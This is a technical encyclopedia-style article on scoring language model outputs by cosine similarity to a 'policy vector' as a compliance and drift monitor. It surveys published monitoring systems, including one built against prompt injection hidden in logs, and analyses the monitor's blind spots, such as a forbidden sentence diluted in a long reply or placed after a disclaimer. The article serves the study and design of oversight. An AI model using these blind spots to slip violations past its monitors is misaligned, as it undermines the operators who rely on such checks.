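# Cosine similarity between model outputs and a policy vector as a measure of alignment

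## How an output is scored against a policy vector

Cosine similarity between model outputs and a policy vector is used to estimate whether a language model's text follows a written rule. A second model, called an encoder, converts the rule and each output into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the rule's vector and the output's vector. The developer treats a score closer to 1 as a sign that the output follows the rule more closely.

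"Policy" here means a written rule or statement of purpose, whereas in reinforcement learning it means a mapping from situations to actions. The method has no settled name. Developers call the result an adherence score, semantic drift, persona drift or trajectory drift, depending on what they compare and whether they report closeness or distance. In all these variants, "policy vector" describes the fixed list of numbers that represents the rule, and "cosine fidelity" describes the score.

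For example, a health service might give its chatbot the rule *do not give individual dosing advice*. The chatbot may explain what a medicine is for but must not tell a particular person how much to take.

### From text to vector

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text of varying length into a fixed number of real numbers, called the text's embedding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, describe the usual method, in which a pretrained language model produces a vector for each word in its context and a pooling step merges these into one vector for the whole text. Some encoders average the word vectors, while others keep only one, such as the vector at the last position in *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a Persian search model. An embedding is usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long. The information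 is in how embeddings are positioned relative to one another, and a person can read little from any single number.

Those positions come from training on pairs. Developers collect texts that belong together in some way, and the web supplies them in bulk: the title and body of a page, the title and abstract of a scientific paper, a question and its answer on a forum. BGE, E5 and GTE, three families of encoders, all learned from pairs of this sort, according to *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025). Training then moves the members of a pair towards each other and moves unrelated texts apart. The standard formula for this, called InfoNCE, gives each text $x$ a penalty

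$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,\,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,\,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(x,\,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

where $y^+$ is the partner of $x$, the $y_i^-$ are unrelated texts, $s$ is a similarity (normally the cosine) and $\tau$ is a small constant that magnifies differences. *Yalda-Embedding* sets $\tau$ to 0.05 and uses as unrelated texts whatever other documents happen to share the training batch.

For example, suppose there is one partner and one unrelated text, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 to $x$. Dividing by 0.05 gives exponents of 16 and 12, so the partner's share of the total is 98% and the penalty is about 0.02. If the unrelated text's cosine were 0.79 instead, the partner's share would be 55% and the penalty about 0.60, so training would adjust the network to widen the gap between the two cosines.

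The formula rewards an encoder for placing a text nearer to its partner than to the other texts, and whoever assembled the pairs decided what counts as a partner. It has no term for rules, permission or truth, so a question about a dose and a reply that states the dose can form a good pair whether or not the reply is correct or permitted.

### The cosine

For two vectors $a$ and $b$, cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

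$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The dot product multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the results. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic, although real embeddings have many more dimensions. If the policy vector is (3, 4) and the output's embedding is (4, 3), their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Against the same policy vector, an output at (−4, 3) would score 0 and one at (−3, −4) would score −1.

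Many systems instead report a distance, usually one minus the cosine, so that a larger number means the output is further from the policy vector. In the example, this distance is 0.04.

A score of −1, 0 or 1 describes the direction of the output's vector relative to the policy vector. It does not by itself mean that the output is "forbidden", "irrelevant" or "compliant", and there is no particular reason to expect an output that breaks the dosing rule to score −1.

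### The check, step by step

With an encoder in hand, the procedure is short.

1. Embed the policy once and store the result. The simplest policy vector is the embedding of the sentence "do not give individual dosing advice" itself, though developers also build one from example replies.
2. Each time the chatbot produces a reply, embed the reply with the same encoder. Vectors from two different encoders are not comparable, even where they have the same number of entries.
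3. Take the cosine between the reply's embedding and the stored vector.
4. Compare the cosine with a threshold, a cut-off score chosen beforehand, or plot it over the course of a conversation and look for a fall.

Suppose the health service sets its threshold at 0.60. A reply that scores 0.71 passes. If a reply scores 0.52, the system can block it, ask the chatbot for another, or send it to a person. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) uses the last option. It measures the cosine distance between a live reply and a stored reply that fits the chatbot's intended persona. If the distance is above a threshold, it sends the live reply for review rather than blocking it outright, because legitimate replies vary too.

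Developers can run this check with an existing text-similarity grader in OpenAI's evaluation tools, which offers "cosine" as one of its metrics. The developer supplies the output, the policy as the reference text, and a pass threshold. The grader then embeds both texts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large encoder.

### Systems that use the score

Published systems differ in what they compare the output with. The most literal version, *SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, January 2026), protects assistants for security analysts against instructions that attackers hide in log files, emails and malware. It sets out five principles, including bans on executing commands found in the material under analysis and on revealing credentials. It embeds the response and each principle, then averages the five cosine similarities between them into a "constitutional adherence score".

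The reported scores stay above 0.92 however strong the attack, while those of a model trained with ordinary Constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles, fall from 0.92 to 0.48. But Ali and colleagues do not name the encoder or compare the scores with anyone's judgement of which responses complied. They also use the score to choose the preferred response in each training pair. A model trained towards a measure will tend to do well on it, so the high scores are weak evidence that the measure tracks compliance. The fall in successful attacks, from 80.4% for the unprotected model to 4.3%, is better evidence that the system works, because those attacks are counted separately, but it does not test whether the cosine measures compliance. Averaging can also hide a broken principle. A response with cosines of 0.9 to four principles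 and 0.4 to the fifth still scores 0.80, even if it broke the fifth.

Other systems compare a model with its own earlier behaviour instead of a written rule. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, March 2026) monitors a model that revises its answers over up to 20 cycles. It computes (1 − cosine)/2 between the embedding of the first answer and that of each later one. This semantic signal has a weight of 0.38 in a "Goal Drift Index", which also includes measures of vocabulary, formatting and the spread of outputs. Experts' drift labels on a calibration set of 18 tasks, with three cycles each, determined the weights.

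Human judgement was therefore used only to fit the combined index. Sahoo and colleagues give no result for the cosine part alone, and it could not raise an alarm by itself, because even an answer pointing in exactly the opposite direction to the baseline would add only 0.38 to an index whose threshold is 0.44. They also concede that the detector may miss the problem if the baseline is already misaligned. For example, a chatbot that gave dosing advice in its first answer and kept giving it would show no drift. The Intent Drift Score in *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* correlates above 0.82 with human ratings, but it also combines several signals (semantic, structural and temporal), so the correlation can't be attributed to any one of them.

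*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, April 2026) isolates the cosine more cleanly. Luo and Laban study simulated conversations in which a language model plays a person with a given age, job and state of mind. They ask the model three fixed questions, about its values, how it copes with stress and its motivation, before the conversation and again as it proceeds. They then plot, turn by turn, one minus the cosine between the embeddings of the new answer and the original one. Because the questions stay fixed, a change of topic should affect the cosine less than it would if they embedded ordinary replies.

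The study uses the measure to compare two ways of presenting the conversation history to the model. With GPT-4o-mini, drift in the answers about stress fell by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 2, when each past message was labelled as the model's own or its partner's. The difference is statistically reliable, but nobody has established how large a change in persona it represents. Human annotators labelled conversations for "echoing", where one speaker slips into the other's role, but did not rate the cosine score. Two of them agreed on 92% of a sample of 200 conversations.

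The fourth system, from July, scores an agent's reasoning instead of its replies. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes it for banks that use AI agents for work such as credit decisions. An agent might keep approving the same share of applications while its stated reasons change, and a monitor that checks only outputs would miss that. The bank therefore embeds the written reasoning from a set of validation runs, at least 500 for the riskiest agents, and averages the vectors into a registered reference called the "Golden Path". People must mark at least a tenth of those runs as acceptable. Once the agent is in use, the monitor computes one minus the cosine between this reference and the average embedding of the most recent reasoning traces.

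Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the monitor in a simulation of 17 agents, where it flagged all seven that had drifted and passed the other ten. They used synthetic vectors, without an encoder or language model, and created the drift by displacing the vectors artificially. The result supports the arithmetic and the calibration of the threshold, but does not show whether bad reasoning would move real embeddings in the same way. They call drift in the traces "necessary-but-not-sufficient", because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

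### Why developers choose it

This method is attractive largely because it takes little compute. Once the policy vector is stored, each check requires one dot product and one pass through an encoder, which is usually much smaller than the monitored model. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) runs a related monitor for coding assistants on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, and each check takes 1.8 seconds once the encoder is in memory. This makes it practical for a team to score every output.

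The check is also repeatable. The same text and the same version of the encoder give the same score, apart from rounding, so a team can rerun last month's outputs and compare. Because this requires a fixed encoder, Narayanan and Nagaraj advise institutions to pin its version and recompute every reference after an update.

Customers who reach a commercial model through an interface cannot see its internal activity, which some monitoring methods read, but they can compute a cosine score from text alone. Wang built the coding monitor for this situation. It compares the user's prompts, not the assistant's outputs, with short examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. In a test on real coding sessions labelled by another language model, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is chance. The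 result is direct evidence for a score made only of cosines, though it concerns prompts.

The check accepts any written policy. Adding a principle takes only one more embedding, whereas a trained classifier needs labelled examples of each new kind of violation. The check returns a score for any sentence, but that score may not be informative. When Wang used abstract maxims such as "verify before claiming done" as references, the AUROC on a synthetic test was 0.51, about the same as chance. The dosing rule, a short general prohibition, looks more like those maxims than like a chatbot's message to a patient.

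### The assumption underneath

All of these uses assume that an output closer to the policy vector in embedding space complies better with the policy. Luo and Laban, unusually, state their version of this assumption openly. They argue that embedding distance can stand in for lost consistency under "the standard assumption that embeddings are approximately invariant to paraphrases".

If paraphrases always have similar embeddings, then two texts with very different embeddings are not paraphrases, so a large distance is a sign that the meaning has changed. But texts with different meanings could also have similar embeddings. Paraphrase invariance therefore does not justify passing an output because it has a high cosine with the policy vector.

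Comparing an output with a written rule makes the assumption even less safe, because a compliant reply seldom paraphrases the rule. "A pharmacist can work out the right amount for you" follows the dosing policy without restating it, while "Someone of your weight should take two tablets" breaks the policy but stays on its subject. The check works only if the encoder places the first reply nearer to the policy than the second, but the encoder was trained on which texts belong together, not on whether one complies with another. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of such thresholds, concludes that developers should treat them as "surface-form" gates, which are more sensitive to a text's wording than to the decision it expresses.

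## What cosine ignores about the length of a vector

The cosine formula divides by the length of each vector, so multiplying either vector by a positive number $c$ leaves the score unchanged. The proof takes two lines:

$$(ca)\cdot b = c\,(a\cdot b) \quad\text{and}\quad \|ca\| = c\,\|a\|,$$

$$\text{so}\quad \cos(ca,b) = \frac{c\,(a\cdot b)}{c\,\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \cos(a,b).$$

In the earlier example, an output at (4, 3) scored 0.96 against the policy vector (3, 4). An output at (8, 6) is twice as long but gets the same score, 48/(5 × 10) = 0.96.

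Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of both the output vector and the policy vector, so neither length affects whether an output passes the check. A developer can therefore build the policy vector by averaging several unit-length embeddings without rescaling the result, even though the average is shorter than 1 when the embeddings point in different directions. The length of the text can still affect the score by changing the output vector's direction. According to *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), the vectors of longer comments point closer to the average of all comments under two common encoders.

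### Vectors of length 1

Many systems rescale every embedding to length 1 before they store it. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) does this with BGE-M3, an encoder whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. Both lengths in the cosine formula are then 1, so the cosine equals the dot product. The ordinary straight-line distance, called Euclidean distance, follows from the cosine too:

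$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b = 2 - 2\cos(a,b).$$

A higher cosine always means a shorter distance, so all three measures rank outputs identically. But a developer who switches measures has to convert the threshold. For example, a cosine of 0.60 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.89.

Cosine similarity and the dot product can rank outputs differently when the output vectors have different lengths. With the policy vector (3, 4), an output at (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 and a dot product of 24. An output at (10, 0) has a lower cosine, 0.6, but a higher dot product, 30. The dot product ranks the second output higher because its vector is longer.

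Feng and Watanabe (2026) prove in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* that when one vector stays fixed, its length multiplies every dot product by the same amount and so does not change the ranking. The policy vector is fixed, so choosing between cosine and dot product in a policy check means deciding whether the length of the output's vector should count.

### What the length may contain

Several researchers have asked whether a vector's length carries information that cosine ignores. One candidate is information content, the negative logarithm of a text's probability, which is higher for rarer words. In *On the Correspondence between the Squared Norm and Information Content*, Amigó, Ghajari and colleagues (2025) compared information content with squared vector length for the 5,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts.

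The correlations were very low for individual words. Amigó and colleagues attribute this to words such as names, which may be rare in the Brown corpus without being rare in general. They then grouped words with similar information content into bands and averaged within each band. The correlation between the band averages ranged from 0.971 for LLaMA 3.1 8B to 0.997 for Word2Vec. This is good evidence of an overall trend, but averaging hides the variation within each band, so the length of a particular word's vector doesn't reliably show how rare the word is.

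The meaning of a long vector also varies between models. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025), nouns and proper nouns have the longest vectors, and rarer words tend to have longer ones, with a rank correlation of 0.49. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that early in the training of the language model OLMo-1B, the length of the vectors that score possible next words increases with word frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then decreases.

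A policy check embeds whole replies, and the length of a reply's vector can depend on how the token vectors are pooled into one, a design choice unrelated to the reply's content. Amigó and colleagues embedded news text of up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they averaged the token vectors, the resulting vector tended to get shorter as the text grew, but when they summed them, it got longer. When they used LLaMA's final token as the embedding, the vector's length levelled off once the text reached around 100 tokens.

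Search offers more direct evidence that length can be useful. Feng and Watanabe trained search models under scoring rules that kept the length of the query's vector, the document's, both or neither. With the encoder Contriever, keeping the document's length raised the score on BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning, from 7.4 to 12.7 out of 100. Those models differed in training as well as in how they ranked documents, so Feng and Watanabe also took the Contriever model trained with document length and ranked documents both ways. It scored 33.4 with the length and 27.3 without, which shows that the length contained information about which documents were relevant.

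The dot product, which takes length into account, does not always do better than cosine. Feng and Watanabe built an encoder from Qwen3-0.6B that scored 10.4 on the BRIGHT retrieval benchmark after training with cosine on the smaller of two datasets, and 0.1 after training with the dot product. In rating how similar two sentences are, length made almost no difference. Contriever's scores had a correlation of 0.788 with human ratings under cosine and 0.784 under the dot product. Feng and Watanabe suggest that length may reflect how specific or dense a document is, but they did not measure either property.

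Vector length may help when the two texts have different roles, as a query and a document do. A policy and a reply also have different roles, but keeping the length could rank a violation higher, because search training teaches a model to use length to represent relevance. A reply that states a dose is highly relevant to a rule about doses, even if it breaks the rule.

A vector's length may also reflect the encoder's confidence, and the evidence for this comes from images. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied image models that learn by raising the cosine between the vectors of two altered copies of the same picture. Changing a vector's length does not change its cosine with any other vector, so each training step pushes the vector at right angles to itself, which makes it longer. By Pythagoras's theorem, a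 vector of length 5 that takes a sideways step of 1 ends up with a length of √26, or about 5.1. The vectors of pictures that resemble many others in the training set receive more of these pushes and tend to end up longer, although other parts of training can shrink them again.

The measurements fit this account. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, gave shorter embeddings to photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different categories. A classifier that used the embeddings was more accurate on photographs with longer embeddings, and human labellers agreed more often about those photographs.

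Text encoders often learn from the same kind of cosine objective, so their vector lengths might behave similarly, though Draganov and colleagues tested only images. If so, the health service could treat a short vector as a sign that a reply is unlike the encoder's training texts and that its score is less reliable. This sign wouldn't show whether the reply contains forbidden advice. It also wouldn't be available from an encoder that returns only unit-length vectors, which is why Amigó and colleagues left NV-Embed out of their study.

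### Rescaling a single axis

Cosine stays the same when every number in a vector grows by the same factor, but it can change when only one axis (one position in the list of numbers) grows. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a dot product of 9 − 1 = 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 8/10 = 0.8.

| First axis | Vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to a third | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 |
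| Unchanged | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| Stretched threefold | (9, 1) and (9, −1) | 80/82 ≈ 0.976 |

The two vectors agree on the first axis and differ on the second. Stretching the first axis gives the agreement more weight, and shrinking it gives the agreement less. Choosing the scaling factor can therefore give the cosine any value between −1 and 1.

This would be harmless if training always settled the scale of each axis. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that it sometimes does not. They study matrix factorization, a method that recommender systems use to predict which items a person will like. The data form a table $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model learns two matrices, $A$ and $B$, such that

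$$X \approx XAB^\top.$$

Each row of $XA$ is a user's embedding and each row of $B$ is an item's. A user's predicted interest in an item is the dot product of the two embeddings.

Now let $D$ be a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each axis by its own positive number. Apply $D$ to $A$ and its inverse to $B$:

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A\,D\,D^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top.$$

The two changes cancel, so every prediction stays the same. But the cosine between two items depends only on $BD^{-1}$, so the rescaling can change it. For example, suppose a user's embedding is (2, 1) and two items have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are 7 and 5. If we multiply the user's first coordinate by 3 and divide the items' first coordinates by 3, the user's embedding becomes (6, 1) and the items' embeddings become (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are still 7 and 5, but the cosine between the items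 falls from 0.8 to 0.

Whether training rules out rescaling by $D$ depends on the penalty term, which discourages large numbers. One common version penalizes the product $AB^\top$. Both the error and the penalty are then the same for every $D$, so training does not favor one set of cosines over another. If the embeddings have as many axes as there are items, one permitted choice of $D$ gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. A second common version penalizes the user and item embeddings separately, which fixes the scale of the axes and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

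They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three rescalings of the same trained model produced very different patterns of cosines between items, even though none was extreme. They compared the patterns by eye and did not score how well each recovered the clusters.

The derivation covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. Cain (2026) extends part of the argument to hidden layers. If one applies an invertible linear map to a hidden layer's vectors and builds the inverse into the weights that follow, the network behaves as before, but the cosines in that layer can change. This matters to a developer who uses vectors from the middle of a language model as embeddings. The argument does not apply to the final output of a text encoder when training compares those outputs directly, because no later layer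 can undo the change.

### Training on the unit sphere

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the algebra but attributes the problem to training a model on dot products and then comparing its embeddings by cosine. If the model must keep its embeddings at length 1 throughout training, rescaling an axis would break that constraint for some of them. InfoNCE with cosine similarity also constrains rescaling, because stretching an axis changes the cosines and therefore the loss.

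Bouhsine's proof wrongly assumes that a stretch along one axis can never make up for a shrinkage along another. For example, four items at (±1, ±1)/√2 all have length 1. If we multiply their first coordinates by √0.5 and their second by √1.5, each squared length is still 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, and applying the inverse scaling to the users' embeddings keeps every user-item dot product the same. But the cosine between the items at (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 changes from 0 to −0.5.

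Adding a fifth item at (1, 0) fixes the argument, because that item's length would fall to about 0.71. In general, the result holds if the items point in sufficiently varied directions, as the texts in a large collection normally would. The reply therefore works in practice, but it depends on a condition that Bouhsine does not state.

Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 *after* training does not have the same effect. It leaves every cosine unchanged, because the cosine already divides by both lengths. The items (3, 1) and (3, −1) still have a cosine of 0.8 after normalization, and the equally valid (1, 1) and (1, −1) still have a cosine of 0. Bouhsine's abstract mentions constraining embeddings "during or after training", but in the body of the paper Bouhsine also concludes that normalizing afterwards fails.

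A developer therefore needs to find out which similarity the encoder was trained with. Unit-length output is not enough to tell. The risk is clearest for a search model that has separate networks for queries and documents and was trained on plain dot products. Multiplying one network's outputs by $D$ and the other's by its inverse leaves every dot product unchanged. If the developer embeds the policy as a query and the reply as a document, their cosine therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of $D$. In the recommender example, the user (2, 1) and the item (3, 1) have a cosine of 0.99. After the rescaling they are at (6, 1) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.81 and the same dot product of 7.

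Bouhsine writes that cosines from sentence encoders trained on the sphere "reflect genuine semantic relationships", but the proof shows only that nobody can rescale the axes without changing what the model learned. Whether the cosine tracks compliance with a dosing rule still depends on the pairs of texts in the training data.

### Shifting the label vectors

Rescaling is not the only change that can alter cosines while a model's behaviour stays the same. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves a related result for softmax classifiers, a class that includes most language models. Such a model turns its input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and has a fixed vector $g(y)$ for each label $y$. In a language model the labels are the possible next tokens. The probability of a label is

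$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Adding the same vector $v$ to every label vector leaves every probability unchanged for every input, because the numerator and every term in the denominator gain the factor $e^{f(x)\cdot v}$, which cancels. But it changes the cosines between labels. For any two different label vectors, Nielsen shows how to choose a $v$ that makes their cosine −1 and another that makes it 1.

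In Nielsen's example, three versions of a model make identical predictions, but the cosine between the vectors for two labels differs in each. In the first version, the vectors are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to both gives (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Adding (−1.25, −0.25) to both original vectors instead gives (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), which point in the same direction and have a cosine of 1.

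Subtracting the average label vector removes this freedom, since any shared shift disappears with it, but the cosine can still mislead. Nielsen gives an example with centred label vectors of length 1, in which two labels with a cosine of about −0.8 can tie for the highest probability. Two others with a cosine of about 0.8 cannot, because a third label lies between them and has a higher probability wherever they tie. The example is also a caution about the defence of the unit sphere, since its vectors have length 1 and their cosines still don't show which labels can tie for the highest probability.

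*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, ICML workshop, 2026) adds a case where cosine does work. A sigmoid classifier decides on each label separately, so an input can have several labels or none. For these models, the cosines between all pairs of label vectors determine which combinations of labels are possible. For a softmax classifier, the possible rankings of the labels depend instead on the cosines between *differences* of label vectors. Adding the same vector $v$ to every label vector leaves these differences unchanged, since $(a+v)-(b+v) = a-b$. Both results fit a principle that *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues) takes from earlier theory, that a measure of similarity should not change when the model's predictions stay the same.

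The theorem concerns label vectors, but a policy check compares embeddings of whole texts. Nielsen states that the result does not settle whether cosine is meaningful between input embeddings. Adding $v$ to $f(x)$ multiplies the term for each label by $e^{v\cdot g(y)}$. This factor differs from label to label, so it does not cancel and the probabilities change. The theorem therefore does not prove that cosines between sentence embeddings are arbitrary.

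The same algebra does apply to some text encoders. InfoNCE is a softmax with candidate documents in place of labels. Some search models use separate networks for queries and documents and learn to pick the right document for each query by dot product. In these models, adding one vector to every document embedding changes the cosines but not the training penalty. If the model is trained with cosine instead, the same shift also changes the penalty, because it changes the directions of the document vectors. A developer who computes cosines between a chatbot's own token vectors, for instance to see whether "dose" lies near "forbidden", faces Nielsen's original problem.

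## Where position matters and where it does not

Cosine ignores the length of a vector, and a developer might hope that it ignores position too. That could mean that a score does not depend on where the reply falls in the conversation, where a sentence falls within the reply, or how much other text surrounds that sentence. Only the first of these holds in general. (Moving the origin of the embedding space changes the cosine as well, as it did with the label vectors.)

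### Place in the conversation

The policy vector is not part of the chatbot's context, which is the text the chatbot reads before it replies. A long conversation therefore cannot displace the vector, and a user cannot cancel it by telling the chatbot to ignore its rules. The encoder reads only the reply, so the reply "A pharmacist can work out the right amount for you" gets the same score at turn 2 and at turn 200.

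A rule in the chatbot's own prompt holds less reliably. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which the user sets one constraint at the start, such as a required style or format. Another language model judged whether each reply followed the constraint. Across eleven models, the share of replies that did fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. When the user replaced the constraint partway through, the share returned to about its first-turn level, but then often fell faster than before.

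The order of instructions matters too. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions with fixed wording and varied only how the instructions arrived. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share was 23% to 63%. Every Qwen model usually followed later instructions over a conflicting operator's policy at the start of the system message, whereas the two gpt-oss models followed the policy in 63% and 76% of the replies that obeyed either side. Most of these instructions were single lines about software tasks, so the figures may not carry over to a medical rule.

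Other factors can matter more than position. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), compliance with identical instructions ranged from 26% when they appeared in a tool description to 65% when the prompt repeated them, but the content of an instruction explained four times as much of the variation as its position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and by 2.1 for GPT-5.2, and it varied even less for models that reason at length before answering. However, the results from long conversations suggest that following a rule is harder to sustain than finding a fact.

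The cosine check is useful here because it compares every reply with the same policy vector. If scores fall late in a conversation, the replies have changed, though the change may be harmless, such as a new topic.

### The same words after a different question

The check embeds only the model's reply, so it cannot account for the conversation. "Yes, go ahead" has the same embedding whatever the user asked. The reply is harmless after "Can I ask you about my prescription?" but breaks the dosing rule after "Should I take a double dose tonight?" Both replies get the same score, so any threshold either passes both or flags both, and is wrong about one of them. A better encoder would not help, because it would receive the same three words each time.

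The developer can instead embed the question and the reply together. The two exchanges then have different embeddings, but the score now depends on what the user wrote. If a user asks "How many tablets should I take?", the embedding reflects dosing even if the chatbot declines to answer. A refusal is also harder to separate from a reply that gives a dose, because both exchanges contain the same user text. The developer should build the policy vector from exchanges as well, so that it represents the same kind of text.

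The question also comes first, which may give it extra weight. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, embedded it with the articles in different orders, and compared each result with the embeddings of the separate articles. Whichever article came first was represented best in both encoders tested, one of which averages its token vectors while the other keeps only the vector of a special token at the start. Each article was 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, so the effect may be weaker in an exchange of two sentences.

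Late chunking is a compromise in which the encoder reads the whole exchange, but the developer averages only the token vectors from the reply. Because each token's vector reflects the surrounding text, "Yes, go ahead" can get a different embedding after each question, even though the average excludes the question's tokens. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that an article's vector moved further from its stand-alone embedding when other articles came before it. They treat this as a loss of information, since a search engine should be able to find every article. When a short reply makes sense only after its question, the developer wants some movement, but the results don't guarantee that this movement separates permission from refusal.

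### Place within the reply

The cosine formula does not use word order. The coordinates of an embedding do not correspond to word positions, and reordering them in the same way in both vectors leaves the cosine unchanged. Any effect of word order has to come from the encoder. If an encoder averaged one fixed vector per word, "take one tablet, not two" and "take two tablets, not one" would have nearly identical embeddings. Modern encoders compute each word's vector from its context and its place in the text, so they can give such sentences different embeddings. The same computation can give some parts of a text more weight than others.

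Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tested how the position of an edit affects a text's embedding. They took 200 texts from each of five collections, including medical papers, product reviews and Reddit posts. They inserted meaningless filler, ranging from 5% to 100% of the original's length, at the beginning, middle or end of each text, then computed the cosine between the embeddings of the original and altered versions. In a parallel test, they removed 10% to 50% of the sentences.

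Changes at the start of a text lowered the cosine most. According to the abstract, inserting filler there reduced the cosine by up to 12.3% more than inserting it at the end. The size of the gap depended on how the encoder represents position. The cosines below are averages for texts that were one-fifth filler.

| How the encoder represents position | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
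| Adds a vector for each position | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotates vectors according to position (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Reduces attention between distant words (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

The gap for RoPE is 15.4%, larger than the maximum in the abstract. Truncation may explain part of this gap. Lee and colleagues cut the end off texts that were too long for an encoder, so filler at the end could be removed before encoding, while filler at the start would cause real sentences to be cut.

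Writers often put their main point first, which could also make the opening look more important. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences and estimated how much each contributed to the embedding of the whole text. Earlier sentences still contributed more, but the correlation between position and contribution was only −0.08 to −0.13. The bias is therefore real, but a sentence's position is a poor predictor of its weight in any one text.

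Lee and colleagues suspected that the bias comes from training on truncated texts, but did not test this. Yu, Han and Park (2026) examined the role of training data more directly in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* They trained eight models to match questions with Wikipedia articles, four times each, with the answers at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, or spread evenly. Every model searched best when the answer was in the same position as in its training. Spreading the answers evenly reduced the sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%.

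The network's design also has some influence on which positions matter. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that in a language model with random weights, the first tokens and the last one already affect the final output more than the middle does. But Yu and colleagues reversed a model's initial tendency by changing its data. The pooling method does not reliably predict which positions matter either. According to *Causal2Vec* (2025), encoders that keep only the last token's vector depend heavily on the end of the text, yet Qwen3-Embedding-8B pools this way and searches better when the answer is near the start.

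That last result comes from *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten published encoders in ten languages. Most scored best when the answer was near the beginning of the document, but NV-Embed-v2 scored best when it was near the end. *PosIR* measured this bias as 1 minus the ratio of an encoder's worst search score to its best across 20 positions. The bias averaged 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for those of about 1,500 to 2,000. Most chatbot replies fall in the shorter group.

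These results come from search, where a tiny change in cosine can reorder documents with similar scores. Yu and colleagues also measured the cosine itself while moving a relevant passage through a document. It changed by about 0.02 between the best and worst positions in models trained on answers at the start or the end, and by less than 0.006 in models trained on answers spread evenly across positions. With a threshold of 0.60, a shift of that size would matter only for replies that score close to 0.60.

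A reply might open with "I can't give individual dosing advice" and end with "but two tablets should be fine". An encoder that gives more weight to the beginning of a text will weight the disclaimer more heavily than the dose. The health service can test its encoder by placing the same forbidden sentence at different positions in otherwise acceptable replies and recording how the scores change.

### How a long reply hides a violation

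Even an encoder with no positional bias can lose a single sentence in a long text. Suppose that a reply has 20 sentences and that the encoder averages their vectors. Nineteen comply and all have the same unit vector $u$, which is also the policy vector. One breaks the rule and has a unit vector $v$ at right angles to $u$. The sum of the vectors is $19u + v$, and dividing it by 20 does not affect the cosine, so

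$$\cos(19u+v,\,u) = \frac{19}{\sqrt{19^2+1^2}} = \frac{19}{\sqrt{362}} \approx 0.999.$$

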